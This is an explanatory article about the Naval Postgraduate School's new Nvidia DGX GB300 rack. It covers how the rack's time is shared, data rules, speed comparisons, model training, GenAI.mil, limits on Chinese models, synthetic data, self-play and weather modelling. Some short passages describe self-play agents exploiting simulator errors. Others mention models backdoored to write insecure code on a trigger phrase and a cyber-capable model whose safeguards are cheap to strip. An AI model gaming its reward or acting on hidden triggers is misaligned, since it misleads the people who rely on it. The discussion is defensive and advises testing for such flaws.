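Mission Control works with the widely used scheduler Slurm and Nvidia's Run:ai, according to Nvidia's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*. It provides the schedulers with information about which GPUs share fast links, so that they don't spread a job over GPUs that communicate slowly. Administrators can keep the rack whole and control access through priorities, or divide it into fixed groups of GPUs, each with its own queue. A fixed group guarantees that GPUs will be free for a class, but they may be idle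 after the class ends while a large job waits in another queue.

For small tasks, administrators can split a GPU into as many as seven parts with 34 GB of memory each. Splitting every GPU this way would let the machine serve up to 504 people at once, although none of them would benefit from the fast links.

Seventy-two GPUs running all year provide 630,720 GPU-hours. An equal share for each of the school's roughly 2,100 resident students and faculty would be about 300 GPU-hours, or one GPU for twelve and a half days. Repairs and gaps between jobs would reduce this share, to about 240 GPU-hours if the GPUs were in use 80% of the time.

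Outside partners will also reduce each user's share. Nvidia wrote in 2025 that the machine would support "thousands of external partners". If 2,000 of them received equal shares, everyone would get only 154 GPU-hours. NPS now describes outside access more narrowly, limiting it to approved research collaborations, which can involve government bodies, operational commands, laboratories and "appropriate" companies. It does not say who approves these collaborations or whether students get priority over them.

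Nobody would really divide the time equally, since many students will never need a GPU and a few projects could use thousands of hours. These invented but realistic jobs show how different the demands are:

| Job | GPUs | Running time | GPU-hours | Number that would fit in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab class for 30 students, each with a seventh of a GPU | 5 | 3 hours | 15 | 42,048 |
| Adapting an existing model for a thesis | 8 | 2 days | 384 | 1,642 |
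| Training a large model on the whole machine | 72 | 30 days | 51,840 | 12 |

If machine time is divided equally, a month-long training job uses 173 people's shares. It also blocks all other users until it finishes, unless the scheduler can pause it.

Large jobs waste some GPU time before they start. Suppose the machine is full of one-day jobs that end at random times, and someone needs all 72 GPUs. The scheduler has to hold each GPU as it becomes free until the last job ends, so the GPUs sit idle for an average of 12 hours each. That wastes 864 GPU-hours, and doing it every week would use up 7% of the machine's annual capacity. Short jobs can fill some of the gaps.

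There is still a good argument for favoring the large jobs. A student who needs one GPU can use the school's older Dell clusters, but nothing else NPS is known to have can hold a model of several terabytes in fast GPU memory. The Foundation's research money also goes to projects that need the machine's "high compute and memory capacity". The argument for small jobs is that the school exists to teach officers, and 30 of them will learn more by running their own jobs than by reading about one professor's large model.

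A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a few trays for classes and theses during the term and give the whole machine to large projects at night, at weekends and between terms. Two trays contain eight GPUs, enough for 56 students at a time if each student uses a seventh of a GPU.

The Naval Postgraduate School says its chief information officer, Trenton Hancock, expects to have to "carefully manage demand" at first. The school could check whether this is working by comparing wait times with GPU use. If students wait for days while most GPUs are idle, the rules for sharing the machine are at fault. If the GPUs are busy, the school has to choose between projects or find more computers. It would need to measure actual GPU use as well as reservations, since a user can reserve eight GPUs and use only one.

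### Which data may go on it

The US military sorts its data by how much protection it needs. Some unclassified information can be shared with anyone. Controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as certain technical drawings or personnel records, has legal limits on who may have it. Classified information has several levels of secrecy and must stay on separate networks. Before a military computer may handle CUI or classified data, security officials must authorize it for that kind of data.

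None of the announcements from NPS, Nvidia or the Foundation gives the authorization level of the DGX GB300, but the machine is almost certainly not for classified data at present. The school says the computer adds capacity to the "NPS.edu network", which is the campus network, and classified work would need a different one.

When the NPS Foundation writes about equipment that runs "across unclassified, CUI and classified environments", it is referring to the earlier gift from Dell, Sterling and Nvidia that equipped the school's AI Technology Center. The Foundation describes the DGX GB300 separately. It says the new machine would allow model training "across domains", which could equally mean subjects such as weather and logistics or levels of secrecy.

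It is harder to tell whether the machine may hold CUI. NPS wants to train models on "operational datasets" and adapt language models for intelligence work, and its planned chatbot is supposed to offer added privacy. All of this would be difficult with public data alone, so the school has probably obtained permission for CUI or intends to. But it also plans to use synthetic (artificial) data where real data are classified or scarce, and researchers would need less of it if the machine could hold the real data.

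NPS could move the machine to a classified network later, since Mission Control can run without any outside connection, but most of the campus could not use it there. Switching back and forth would be slow, because the school would have to remove or wipe every drive that had held classified data. Dividing the GPUs between users keeps their jobs separate, but it does not by itself authorize the machine for more sensitive data.

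Officers from allied countries study at NPS, and some controlled unclassified information (CUI) is closed to foreign citizens. If the machine holds any of this restricted information, administrators have to control access to each project's files and to every model that researchers train on them, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data.

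## Is it the US military's most powerful supercomputer?

In July 2026 Military Times called the DGX GB300 "the Pentagon's most powerful supercomputer". The Next Web agreed, adding "for the moment". Neither named a machine that the DGX GB300 had overtaken. NPS says only that it has the first DGX GB300 in the US military.

The DGX GB300 is about a hundredth as fast as the US military's fastest supercomputer on the usual test for ranking supercomputers. It could be the military's most powerful by the speed that Nvidia advertises, although a laboratory that works for the Pentagon has a computer that is about as fast or faster.

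The mistake may come from Nvidia's marketing, which calls the DGX GB300 the highest-performing AI system "available for enterprises". Military Times repeated that line in its next sentence. But a buyer of Nvidia's fastest system may also own a faster computer with a much larger number of older chips.

### One machine, several speeds

The higher, "sparse" speeds that the Naval Postgraduate School lists (1,440 PFLOPS for FP4 and 720 for FP8) apply only if the zeros that the chip skips follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four numbers. Engineers can create this pattern by setting the smaller half of a model's parameters to zero and then retraining the model to recover the lost accuracy. Most models have not been changed this way, so the "dense" speeds, for which the chip does every multiplication, are more useful.

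Nvidia labels the 720 PFLOPS for FP8 "without sparsity" on its DGX GB300 page, but the school's version is more likely to be right. Nvidia lists the previous model, the GB200 NVL72, at 720 PFLOPS for both FP8 and dense FP4. These chips normally do eight-bit arithmetic at half the speed of four-bit, so the FP8 figure probably assumes sparsity.

The school's table stops at FP8, but Nvidia publishes the remaining speeds under the machine's other name, the GB300 NVL72. The table below compares the GB300 NVL72 with Nvidia's figures for the GB200. All speeds are dense. Where Nvidia gives only a sparse speed, the table lists half of it.

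| Number format | GB300 (PFLOPS) | GB200 (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1,080 | 720 |
| FP8 | 360 | 360 |
| FP16 | 180 | 180 |
| FP32 | 6 | 5.76 |
| FP64 | 0.1 | 2.88 |

The new model is 50% faster than the old one at 4-bit arithmetic (FP4) and almost 29 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). Nvidia apparently removed most of the 64-bit circuits to make room for more 4-bit ones. That suits the main customers for these racks, which are companies that run language models.

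These figures count only the GPUs. The 36 CPUs can do roughly another 0.13 PFLOPS in FP64, judging by their core count and clock speed, so they are faster than the GPUs, but only in this format.

### How supercomputers are ranked

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest publicly known computers twice a year since 1993. It uses a test called Linpack, in which the computer solves a huge set of linear equations in FP64. Solving *n* equations with *n* unknowns takes about ⅔*n*³ operations. The operators choose *n* large enough to fill most of the memory, time the run, and divide the number of operations by the time.

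Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the list, report that Carpenter, an Army machine in Vicksburg, Mississippi, solved 7.46 million equations. That takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, so at Carpenter's score of 11.6 PFLOPS, the run must have lasted more than six and a half hours.

A Linpack score therefore measures the speed of a whole machine at work, while Nvidia's PFLOPS figures are theoretical maximums that assume every circuit is always busy. AI companies prefer to quote low-precision speeds partly because their models run at low precision and partly because the numbers are much bigger.

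The slowest machine on the June 2026 list scored 2.66 PFLOPS, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), more than ten times what the DGX GB300 could reach in FP64 even using its CPUs. A rack of the previous model, the GB200, would have come close to making the list. The Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai has a GB200 system with as many cores as four racks, and it scored 10.46 PFLOPS, or about 2.6 per rack.

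TOP500 also publishes results for HPL-MxP, a test that allows lower-precision arithmetic. The computer uses it to find an approximate solution, then repeatedly calculates the remaining error at higher precision and corrects for it until the answer is as accurate as one calculated in 64-bit arithmetic. China's LineShine leads the Linpack ranking with 2,198 PFLOPS, ahead of El Capitan in California with 1,809, but on HPL-MxP El Capitan comes first with 16,700 PFLOPS and LineShine is fourth with 7,920.

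Nvidia's recent chips gain the most from this method. The Japanese company SoftBank has a system of about 4,100 B200 GPUs, which are closely related to the ones in Monterey. It ran 24 times faster on HPL-MxP than on Linpack. At the same speed per GPU, 72 of them would reach about 58 PFLOPS on HPL-MxP, five times Carpenter's Linpack score. So the DGX GB300 could be very good at some problems that need accurate answers, if someone can rewrite the program to use the method.

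Linpack also exaggerates the gap because many simulations spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them. On HPCG, a test that imitates such simulations, El Capitan gets only 17.4 PFLOPS, about 1% of its Linpack score. The GPUs in Monterey can read 576 TB per second from their memory. Carpenter has 2,880 processors that AMD rates at about 461 GB per second each, or about 1,330 TB per second in total. By this measure, Carpenter is only 2.3 times as fast.

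### The Pentagon's other machines

The Pentagon's shared supercomputers belong to the High Performance Computing Modernization Program (HPCMP). Three of its large machines appear below beside the DGX GB300. The Army Research Laboratory's entry comes from TOP500. The ranks are from June 2026 and are probably still roughly right, because only 27 systems were new in November, a record low according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

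| Machine | Linpack score (PFLOPS) | FP64 maximum (PFLOPS) | GPUs in the TOP500 entry | Installed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Army | 11.62 | 12.47 | None | 2023 | 168 |
| Blueback CPU, Navy | 10.30 | 11.09 | None | 2024 | 181 |
| HPE Cray EX, Army Research Laboratory | 4.87 | 6.84 | None | 2025 | 309 |
| DGX GB300, NPS | None published | 0.1 (GPUs only) | Not listed; has 72 | 2026 | None |

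If each computer runs at its theoretical maximum, Carpenter is about 125 times as fast in FP64 as the rack's GPUs alone, or about 54 times as fast as the rack's GPUs and CPUs combined.

Carpenter's CPUs have no circuits for FP8 or FP4, so estimating its speed in these shorter formats requires a generous assumption. If its speed doubled each time the numbers became half as long, down to eight bits, it would reach about 100 PFLOPS in FP8 and go no faster in FP4.

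| Format | Carpenter | DGX GB300 (GPUs only) |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 22 hours | 116 days |
| FP8 | 2.8 hours at best | 46 minutes |
| FP4 | 2.8 hours at best | 15 minutes |

Scientists whose programs need FP64 throughout would be better off applying for time on Carpenter. The rack is better for adapting a language model, and much easier to program for that purpose.

Military Times mentioned the Vicksburg center but not Carpenter's speed. Owen told the outlet that the center is for operational use, while NPS focuses on research and improving models. The difference is smaller than he suggested, because TOP500 lists Carpenter's use as research and HPCMP exists largely to serve the Pentagon's scientists, engineers and weapons testers.

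Blueback is closer to the DGX GB300 in AI performance than the table suggests, because its TOP500 entry covers only the CPU part. The Navy also planned to include 128 AMD MI300A chips, which combine a CPU and a GPU, and 24 Nvidia L40 GPUs. AMD rates the MI300A at nearly 2 PFLOPS in dense FP8, so 128 of them would have about 250 PFLOPS, roughly 70% of the DGX GB300's figure. In FP4, the DGX GB300 would be more than four times as fast as the MI300As.

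The strongest challenger is TX-GAIN, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory installed in 2025. MIT runs the laboratory for the Department of Defense. Meuer and colleagues record that TX-GAIN uses Nvidia's H100 GPUs and scored 13.4 PFLOPS on Linpack, more than Carpenter. Its core count implies 636 GPUs. An H100 does between 1.5 and 2 PFLOPS in dense FP8, depending on the version, so TX-GAIN's total is 950 to 1,270 PFLOPS, about three times that of the rack in Monterey. The H100 has no FP4 circuits, but if TX-GAIN does four-bit work at its FP8 speed, the two machines are about equal for that work. In FP64, two of TX-GAIN's GPUs are faster than all 72 in Monterey.

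So the claim depends on whether TX-GAIN counts as a US military computer. The laboratory does military research, mostly with military funding, but a university operates it and its staff are not government employees. NPS is a Navy command, so its computer is more clearly military.

The military may also have faster computers whose speeds are not public. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, does not publish the speed of its computers. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to provide the agency with high-performance computing as a service. That contract probably bought at least as much AI computing as one DGX GB300 rack provides.

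The Pentagon also rents AI from companies. In July 2025 its AI office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcements didn't include the number of GPUs, and renting access to a model is different from having a supercomputer. But through these contracts, military staff may be able to run language models on larger systems than the DGX GB300.

"The Pentagon's fastest publicly known single rack for low-precision AI" would be a much safer description. It would also have made a worse headline.

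### Bigger computers elsewhere in government and industry

The nuclear weapons laboratories have far larger computers, but these belong to the Department of Energy. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has a Linpack score about 18,000 times the maximum FP64 performance of the rack's GPUs. Los Alamos plans two more supercomputers, Mission and Vision, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026). Both will use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the one in Monterey, and the department expects to fully deploy them in 2027 and 2028.

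Civilian universities have larger AI systems too. The University of Florida, which received Nvidia's earlier gift, now has a machine with 504 B200 GPUs, judging by its core count in the TOP500 list. That is seven times as many GPUs as NPS has.

The gap with the AI industry is even wider. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system from 2023, has a core count that implies 14,400 H100s. That makes it about 80 times as fast as the DGX GB300 in dense FP8 and more than 8,000 times as fast in FP64. Eagle is small by the standards of frontier AI companies. xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s, which gave it about 550 times the rack's FP8 speed. Companies are now building sites that draw a gigawatt of electricity, enough to power about 7,400 such racks if none of it went to cooling or other equipment.

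NPS therefore cannot compete with these companies in training the largest models. It can give a few dozen researchers at a time fast access to recent chips, which is a more modest and realistic goal for a school of its size.

### Whether it is the first

The school's own claim is narrow, and no public evidence contradicts it. Nvidia, which knows who has bought its DGX systems, has repeated the claim in its publicity, but neither Nvidia nor NPS would be likely to disclose a classified purchase.

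The TOP500 list can't rule out that another military site has a GB300 rack, because a single rack is too slow in FP64 to qualify. The word "DGX" also narrows the claim. It is Nvidia's brand, so a base that bought Lenovo's version of the rack would not have a DGX GB300.

The Next Web went further and wrote that the donation "lands the hardware inside a military institution for the first time". If "the hardware" means this exact model, that only repeats what the school says. But the sentence immediately follows a remark about the Pentagon's growing demand for Nvidia's chips and the company's sales of "similar systems" to governments, so readers could easily think it means Nvidia's AI hardware in general. That would be false, because the school's own Dell clusters already had Nvidia GPUs.

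## Training and running AI models at the school

Users of the DGX GB300 can train a new model from scratch, fine-tune an existing one, or run one as it is. Training from scratch gives the most control over what goes into the model, but it needs far more data and computing. Nvidia advertises that the machine can "train foundation models in house", which is true of small models but unrealistic for the largest.

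### How long training takes

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. For each token in the training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how each should change. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

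If the chips achieve 40% of their dense FP8 maximum of 360 PFLOPS, the machine performs 1.44 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens requires 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, which takes about 53,000 seconds, or 15 hours, at that rate.

| Training run | Operations | Time in FP8 | Time in FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 15 hours | 30 hours |
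| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 58 days | 116 days |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 22 years | 44 years |

The 15-hour run follows a 2022 rule of thumb from Google DeepMind researchers that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. The training text would still total some 120 billion words, or more than a million long books. Developers often train small models for much longer, because more text improves a model without increasing the computation needed to run it. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Doing the same in Monterey would use 100,000 GPU-hours, about 16% of the machine's annual capacity, and $47,000 of electricity at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour.

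California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NPS would need about 90 of these racks to finish a training run of that size in three months. One rack would take about 22 years, and the hardware would be obsolete well before then.

The 40% is optimistic for a school. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, with expert engineers tuning the run. Its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took a reported 1.3 million hours on H100 GPUs, which works out to about 16% of those chips' FP16 speed, though that total may include more than the final run. If NPS reached only 16%, the 58-day run would take nearly five months.

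Other factors can make training faster or slower than these estimates. Some steps usually need more precision than FP8, which slows the run. FP4 could make it up to three times as fast, and Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in FP4 in 2025, but few students will want to spend thesis time debugging FP4 training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the formula. Very long documents add work that the formula leaves out. The estimates also assume that one project has all 72 GPUs and that training succeeds on the first attempt, which rarely happens.

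A research group that needs more computing power could turn to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government and works with NPS. Nvidia describes MITRE's Federal AI Sandbox as a secure place for federal agencies to experiment. The sandbox runs on a DGX SuperPOD, a cluster of many Nvidia machines.

Training from scratch makes most sense for data that ordinary language models have never seen, such as ship positions, sonar recordings or engine readings. These models can be small. If each position report counted as one token, the whole rack could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion reports in about 14 minutes at the same 40% utilization. Realistic reports would take several tokens each, but collecting and cleaning the data would still take far longer than training.

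### Fine-tuning a model or only running it

For most projects that involve text, fine-tuning is the better starting point. The existing model has already learned grammar, programming and many facts about the world, so the new examples only have to train it for a specialized task. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Eight of the GPUs could do that in about 44 minutes at 40% of their FP8 speed. A student who had those GPUs for two days could repeat it about 65 times with different settings.

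Memory is often the tighter limit. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer stores corrections and running averages as well as the parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model therefore needs 1.1 TB, which fits on eight GPUs. A trillion-parameter model would need 16 TB of the rack's 20 TB, leaving little for the text it learns from.

Engineers get around this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical table of parameters in a large model might have 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million numbers. LoRA represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and one 16 by 8,192. Together these have 262,144 numbers, 0.4% as many. Training fewer numbers can limit how much the model learns, but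 several projects can share one base model, with each storing only its own small addition.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts that change. If a port closes or an instruction expires, somebody has to train the model again, and it may still give the old answer. The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages in a database of documents and the model reads them along with the question. The program can also check whether the person asking has permission to see each document. A fine-tuned model cannot reliably apply those permissions to its training data, because the data have become part of its parameters.

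A simple test shows whether a fine-tuned model is likely to repeat confidential text. Before training, researchers add an invented sentence containing a random number to the data. Afterwards, they give the model the start of the sentence. If it supplies the right number, it has memorized the sentence and may have memorized real ones too. A wrong number is weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the sentence, since a different prompt may still produce it.

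Running a finished model requires no training data, and the rack has ample memory for it. A model with a trillion parameters stored at four bits each takes up about 0.5 TB. A single tray of four GPUs has 1.1 TB of memory, enough for the model and many conversations. Speed depends largely on memory bandwidth, because the GPUs must read the parameters they use for every new token. Four GPUs can read a combined 32 TB per second, so they can read all 0.5 TB at most 64 times per second. Each pass can produce the next token for many users at once. Models that use only some of their parameters per token can run faster.

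A sensible project starts by running an existing model, with retrieval if the answers depend on Navy documents, and scoring its answers to questions that the team keeps out of any training. If a fine-tuned model doesn't score higher on the same questions, the team has no reason to maintain it.

### NPS GPT and the Pentagon's own chatbot

The first use Pugh named for the machine in October 2025 was NPS GPT, the private campus chatbot, but he did not say which model it would be based on. Neither Nvidia nor NPS mentioned the chatbot in their July 2026 announcements, and there is no public sign that it has launched.

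One tray, a bit less than 6% of the rack, could serve a trillion-parameter model to a good part of the campus. A lack of computing power is therefore an unlikely reason for the silence.

A more likely one is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, which opened about six weeks after Nvidia published Pugh's remarks. It offers commercial AI models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. According to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, by early February 2026 the Navy had made it "the mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy, including those at NPS. The Air Force decided to retire its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army kept access to its earlier models. NPS would now have to justify launching a general chatbot.

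The service began with Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three had clearance at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data. Users can therefore already work with CUI there, which weakens the privacy argument for a campus chatbot. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT also lets users set up "custom GPTs" with their own instructions and files. For routine staff work, these may do most of what an officer would want from a fine-tuned model.

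Anthropic's Claude was also supposed to join the service. The company wanted contract terms barring the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed any lawful use, called Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products. In late August a federal judge ruled against the government, but Claude was still absent when the other two models were added. A school that runs its own copy of a model is less exposed to disputes like this because the supplier cannot withdraw a file the school already has. The Pentagon could still order the school to delete it.

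GenAI.mil has grown quickly. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users after almost two months, and the Department of War (2026) counted more than 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would be fewer than 60 per person over that time, so many users had probably tried it a few times and stopped. More recently, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the Pentagon's top AI officer had put weekly use at more than two million people, about two-thirds of everyone the service is meant for.

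NPS still has good reasons to run its own models. Researchers can change an open-weight model's parameters, look at its internal calculations, and keep the same version for a whole study, while a commercial provider may replace its model halfway through. GenAI.mil was not built for officers from allied countries, so a campus model might be easier to open to them. But the school would have to update the model, keep it secure, and help people use it. Few people will use a chatbot that is a year behind the commercial ones. A research service with several models would be a better use of the rack than a second general chatbot.

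### Open-weight models and the limits on Chinese ones

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, usually under a license that allows changes. NPS could keep such a model on campus and fine-tune it without sending data to its developer. Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have all released open-weight models. The Pentagon has also become more interested in them. In May 2026 it signed agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists Nvidia among them, along with Reflection, a startup that makes open models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Breaking Defense (2026) that working with open-source providers was "a new effort here at the department", and that depending on one partner was irresponsible.

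Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, but a military school cannot use all of them. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (AGORA), Congress singled out DeepSeek and gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to order its AI off the department's systems. The ban also covers High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and forbids contractors to use either company's AI in their work for the department. It applies even if the school runs the model on its own computer with no connection to China.

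For other Chinese developers, the law only required the Secretary to consider a ban. He can ban AI that he judges a risk to national security if its developer is based in China, under Chinese control, or on certain government lists. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, joined one of those lists in June 2026. Being listed mainly keeps a company from getting defense contracts, according to CBS News' *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*. Downloading a free model is not a contract, so the listing alone does not forbid it. A student who wants to use Qwen should ask whether the Secretary has issued guidance on it and whether the Navy or the school has a stricter rule.

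The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research and for "evaluation, training, testing, or other analysis" that national security requires. NPS would have a reasonable argument for a waiver to study how DeepSeek's models behave, but a much weaker one for building NPS GPT on them.

In October the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), the order also covered other companies' products developed with DeepSeek. The order does not govern the Navy, but NPS too may be unable to tell from a model's name where it came from. For example, DeepSeek has published fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama. Llama is American, but the defense act appears to cover these versions because DeepSeek developed them. The House Homeland Security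 Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warned in November that people can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Before fine-tuning a model, a project should record the base model, its exact version and who has modified it.

The two committees also argued that Chinese models can have flaws that ordinary tests miss. A model from any country could have such flaws. For example, someone could have trained it to write insecure code in response to a certain phrase, and testers who never used the phrase would not find the problem. Sending data abroad is a different danger. A file of parameters cannot open a network connection by itself, but the software that comes with a model can, so that software needs a separate check.

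Some Chinese models are interesting to the school because they are dangerous. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST rated a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber operations. Removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so the Secretary could ban its AI too. But attackers can download the model, and officers who study network defense would learn from testing it on an isolated part of the machine.

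### What NPS wants to train

Movement, sensor and maintenance records are the obvious candidates for the training on "operational datasets" that the Naval Postgraduate School plans, and the small models described above would be enough for many of them. The language models for planning and intelligence could summarize reports, compare a draft plan with doctrine or identify missing information. Their main risk is plausible-sounding mistakes, so an evaluation should count invented sources and omitted facts as well as ask officers whether they liked the answer.

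The school also wants to train AI to withstand "contested environments", where an enemy may jam a sensor or disguise a vehicle. In one common method, researchers search for the small change to an input that causes the largest error, add the altered example to the training data, and repeat. This can multiply the computation needed for training several times, because each example needs its own search. The method protects best against the kinds of change the researchers thought of. NPS also plans to assess new AI before the fleet adopts it, and a separate team should choose the attacks for those assessments.

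The school's plans for synthetic data, fleet tactics and red-against-blue training all depend on artificial experience.

### Synthetic data

When real data are secret or scarce, researchers can generate synthetic data with a physical simulation, such as a program that draws a ship from any angle in any weather, or with an AI model that imitates existing examples. Simulation has the advantage of labeling everything correctly, because the ship in each image is specified before the program draws it.

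RarePlanes, a 2020 study, is one of the clearest defense-related tests of training on artificial images. Researchers at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, worked with the simulation company AI.Reverie to collect 253 real satellite scenes, in which people had marked 14,700 aircraft, and to generate 50,000 artificial images with about 630,000 aircraft. They trained aircraft detectors on the real images, the artificial ones, and mixtures of both. Detectors trained only on artificial images did clearly worse on real scenes, but those trained first on artificial images and then on about a tenth of the real ones came close to those trained on all the real data.

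That is encouraging for sparse data, but less so for data that NPS cannot get at all, because the last tenth mattered so much. Aircraft on a runway are also easy to simulate because their shapes are public and they stand still. An enemy radar is harder. If the public description of its signal is wrong, every simulated signal will repeat the error, and the model will learn to identify, with high confidence, a signal the radar doesn't emit. Someone with access to the secret measurements could correct the simulation, but its output might then be classified too.

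Researchers may not notice that their training data is unrealistic if they test the model on the same kind of data. A ship detector may learn to rely on the unusually clean edges of simulated ships, score 99% on simulated images and fail at sea. The test set has to contain real data, even if it is small. For classified subjects, NPS could train the model on campus and have a cleared laboratory test it on the real data and report back only a score.

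### Learning tactics by self-play

In self-play, AI agents learn by competing in a simulation. At first they act almost at random. The program rewards whatever leads to a win, such as protecting a convoy, and adjusts the agents to do it more often. As the blue side improves, the red side has to find better tactics, so the training gets harder without anyone writing new scenarios. Researchers usually keep old opponents in the training, because an agent that faces only the latest one can lose the ability to beat the others.

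The best-known military experiment of this type was a tournament held in August 2020 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in close combat with guns. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent that had practiced in about four billion simulated fights, including some against other AI pilots. The agent then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0.

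In the simulation, the AI agent always knew exactly where its opponent was, a large advantage that no real pilot has. It also tended to attack head-on at very close range, which training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. When DARPA and the Air Force moved AI pilots to the X-62A, a modified F-16, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In September 2023 the X-62A, with safety pilots aboard, flew against a crewed F-16, but DARPA did not say who won.

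Fleet tactics are even harder to learn, because a battle at sea involves many units, incomplete information and decisions whose results appear hours later. Scotty Black and Christian Darken, who study AI for wargames at NPS, wrote in 2024 that this kind of learning had not yet reached human level in long, complex combat simulations. They were trying to divide the problem into layers, with a commander agent setting goals and lower-level agents working out how to achieve them.

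The new rack helps less here than with language models. Many combat simulators run on CPUs, and the rack's 36 CPUs have 2,592 cores in total. If one fight takes a second on one core, running four billion on all the cores would take 18 days, or almost three years if each fight takes a minute. Most of the GPUs would be nearly idle during that time. The school would need simulators that run on GPUs, simpler scenarios, or methods that learn from fewer fights.

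Agents also exploit errors in the simulator. If it lets ships refuel instantly or gives missiles slightly too much range, agents trained by self-play will probably learn a tactic that depends on the error, and the tactic may look like a brilliant new idea. To check it, researchers can replay it in a second simulator written by different people, or vary the doubtful numbers, for example by cutting the missile's range by 10%. If the tactic works only with the original settings, it is probably useless to a fleet.

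An AI trained by self-play can also fail against unfamiliar tactics, even when the rules are perfect. In 2023 a team led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained an AI solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that had learned by self-play and was stronger than any human. Their AI won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It won by setting up positions that KataGo misjudged and that its usual opponents never created. NPS could test a finished blue team the same way, by freezing it, giving a new red team plenty of GPU time to learn to beat it, and measuring how soon blue starts to lose.

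## Simulating weather and the ocean

Weather forecasting is the oldest use on the school's list, and it makes different demands on a computer from language models or wargames.

### How a physics-based forecast works

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into columns and each column into layers, forming a three-dimensional grid of boxes. It stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity for each box. It uses equations for motion, mass and heat to calculate how fast each value is changing, multiplies that rate by a short time step, and adds the result to the current value. If the air in a box is cooling by 0.001°C per second and the step is 450 seconds, the new temperature is 0.45°C lower. The model then repeats the calculation with the new values.

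The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the model that others are usually measured against. The model advances in steps of 7.5 minutes, so a ten-day forecast needs 1,920 of them. Its grid has roughly 6.4 million columns with 137 layers each, or almost 900 million boxes. Anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud, has to be represented by an approximate formula.

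The model also needs a starting state. Satellites, balloons, ships and aircraft measure only part of the atmosphere, so forecasters combine the new measurements with the previous forecast and give more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. If the forecast for a place is 20°C, a thermometer reads 22°C and the two are equally reliable, the model starts from 21°C.

Good starting data can matter as much as a good model, and a faster computer in Monterey would not supply better measurements. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared global models from weather services around the world, using 122 ten-day forecasts for 2024. Every physics model improved when it started from ECMWF's data instead of its own center's, and the German model's temperature errors became indistinguishable from those of ECMWF's model.

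### The price of detail

Making the grid ten times finer in both horizontal directions multiplies the number of columns by 100. The time step usually has to shrink tenfold too, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or a wave crosses too many boxes in one step. The total work therefore increases by a factor of about 1,000, even with the same number of layers. A forecast that takes one minute on a 50 km grid would take almost 17 hours on a 5 km grid and nearly two years on a 500 m grid.

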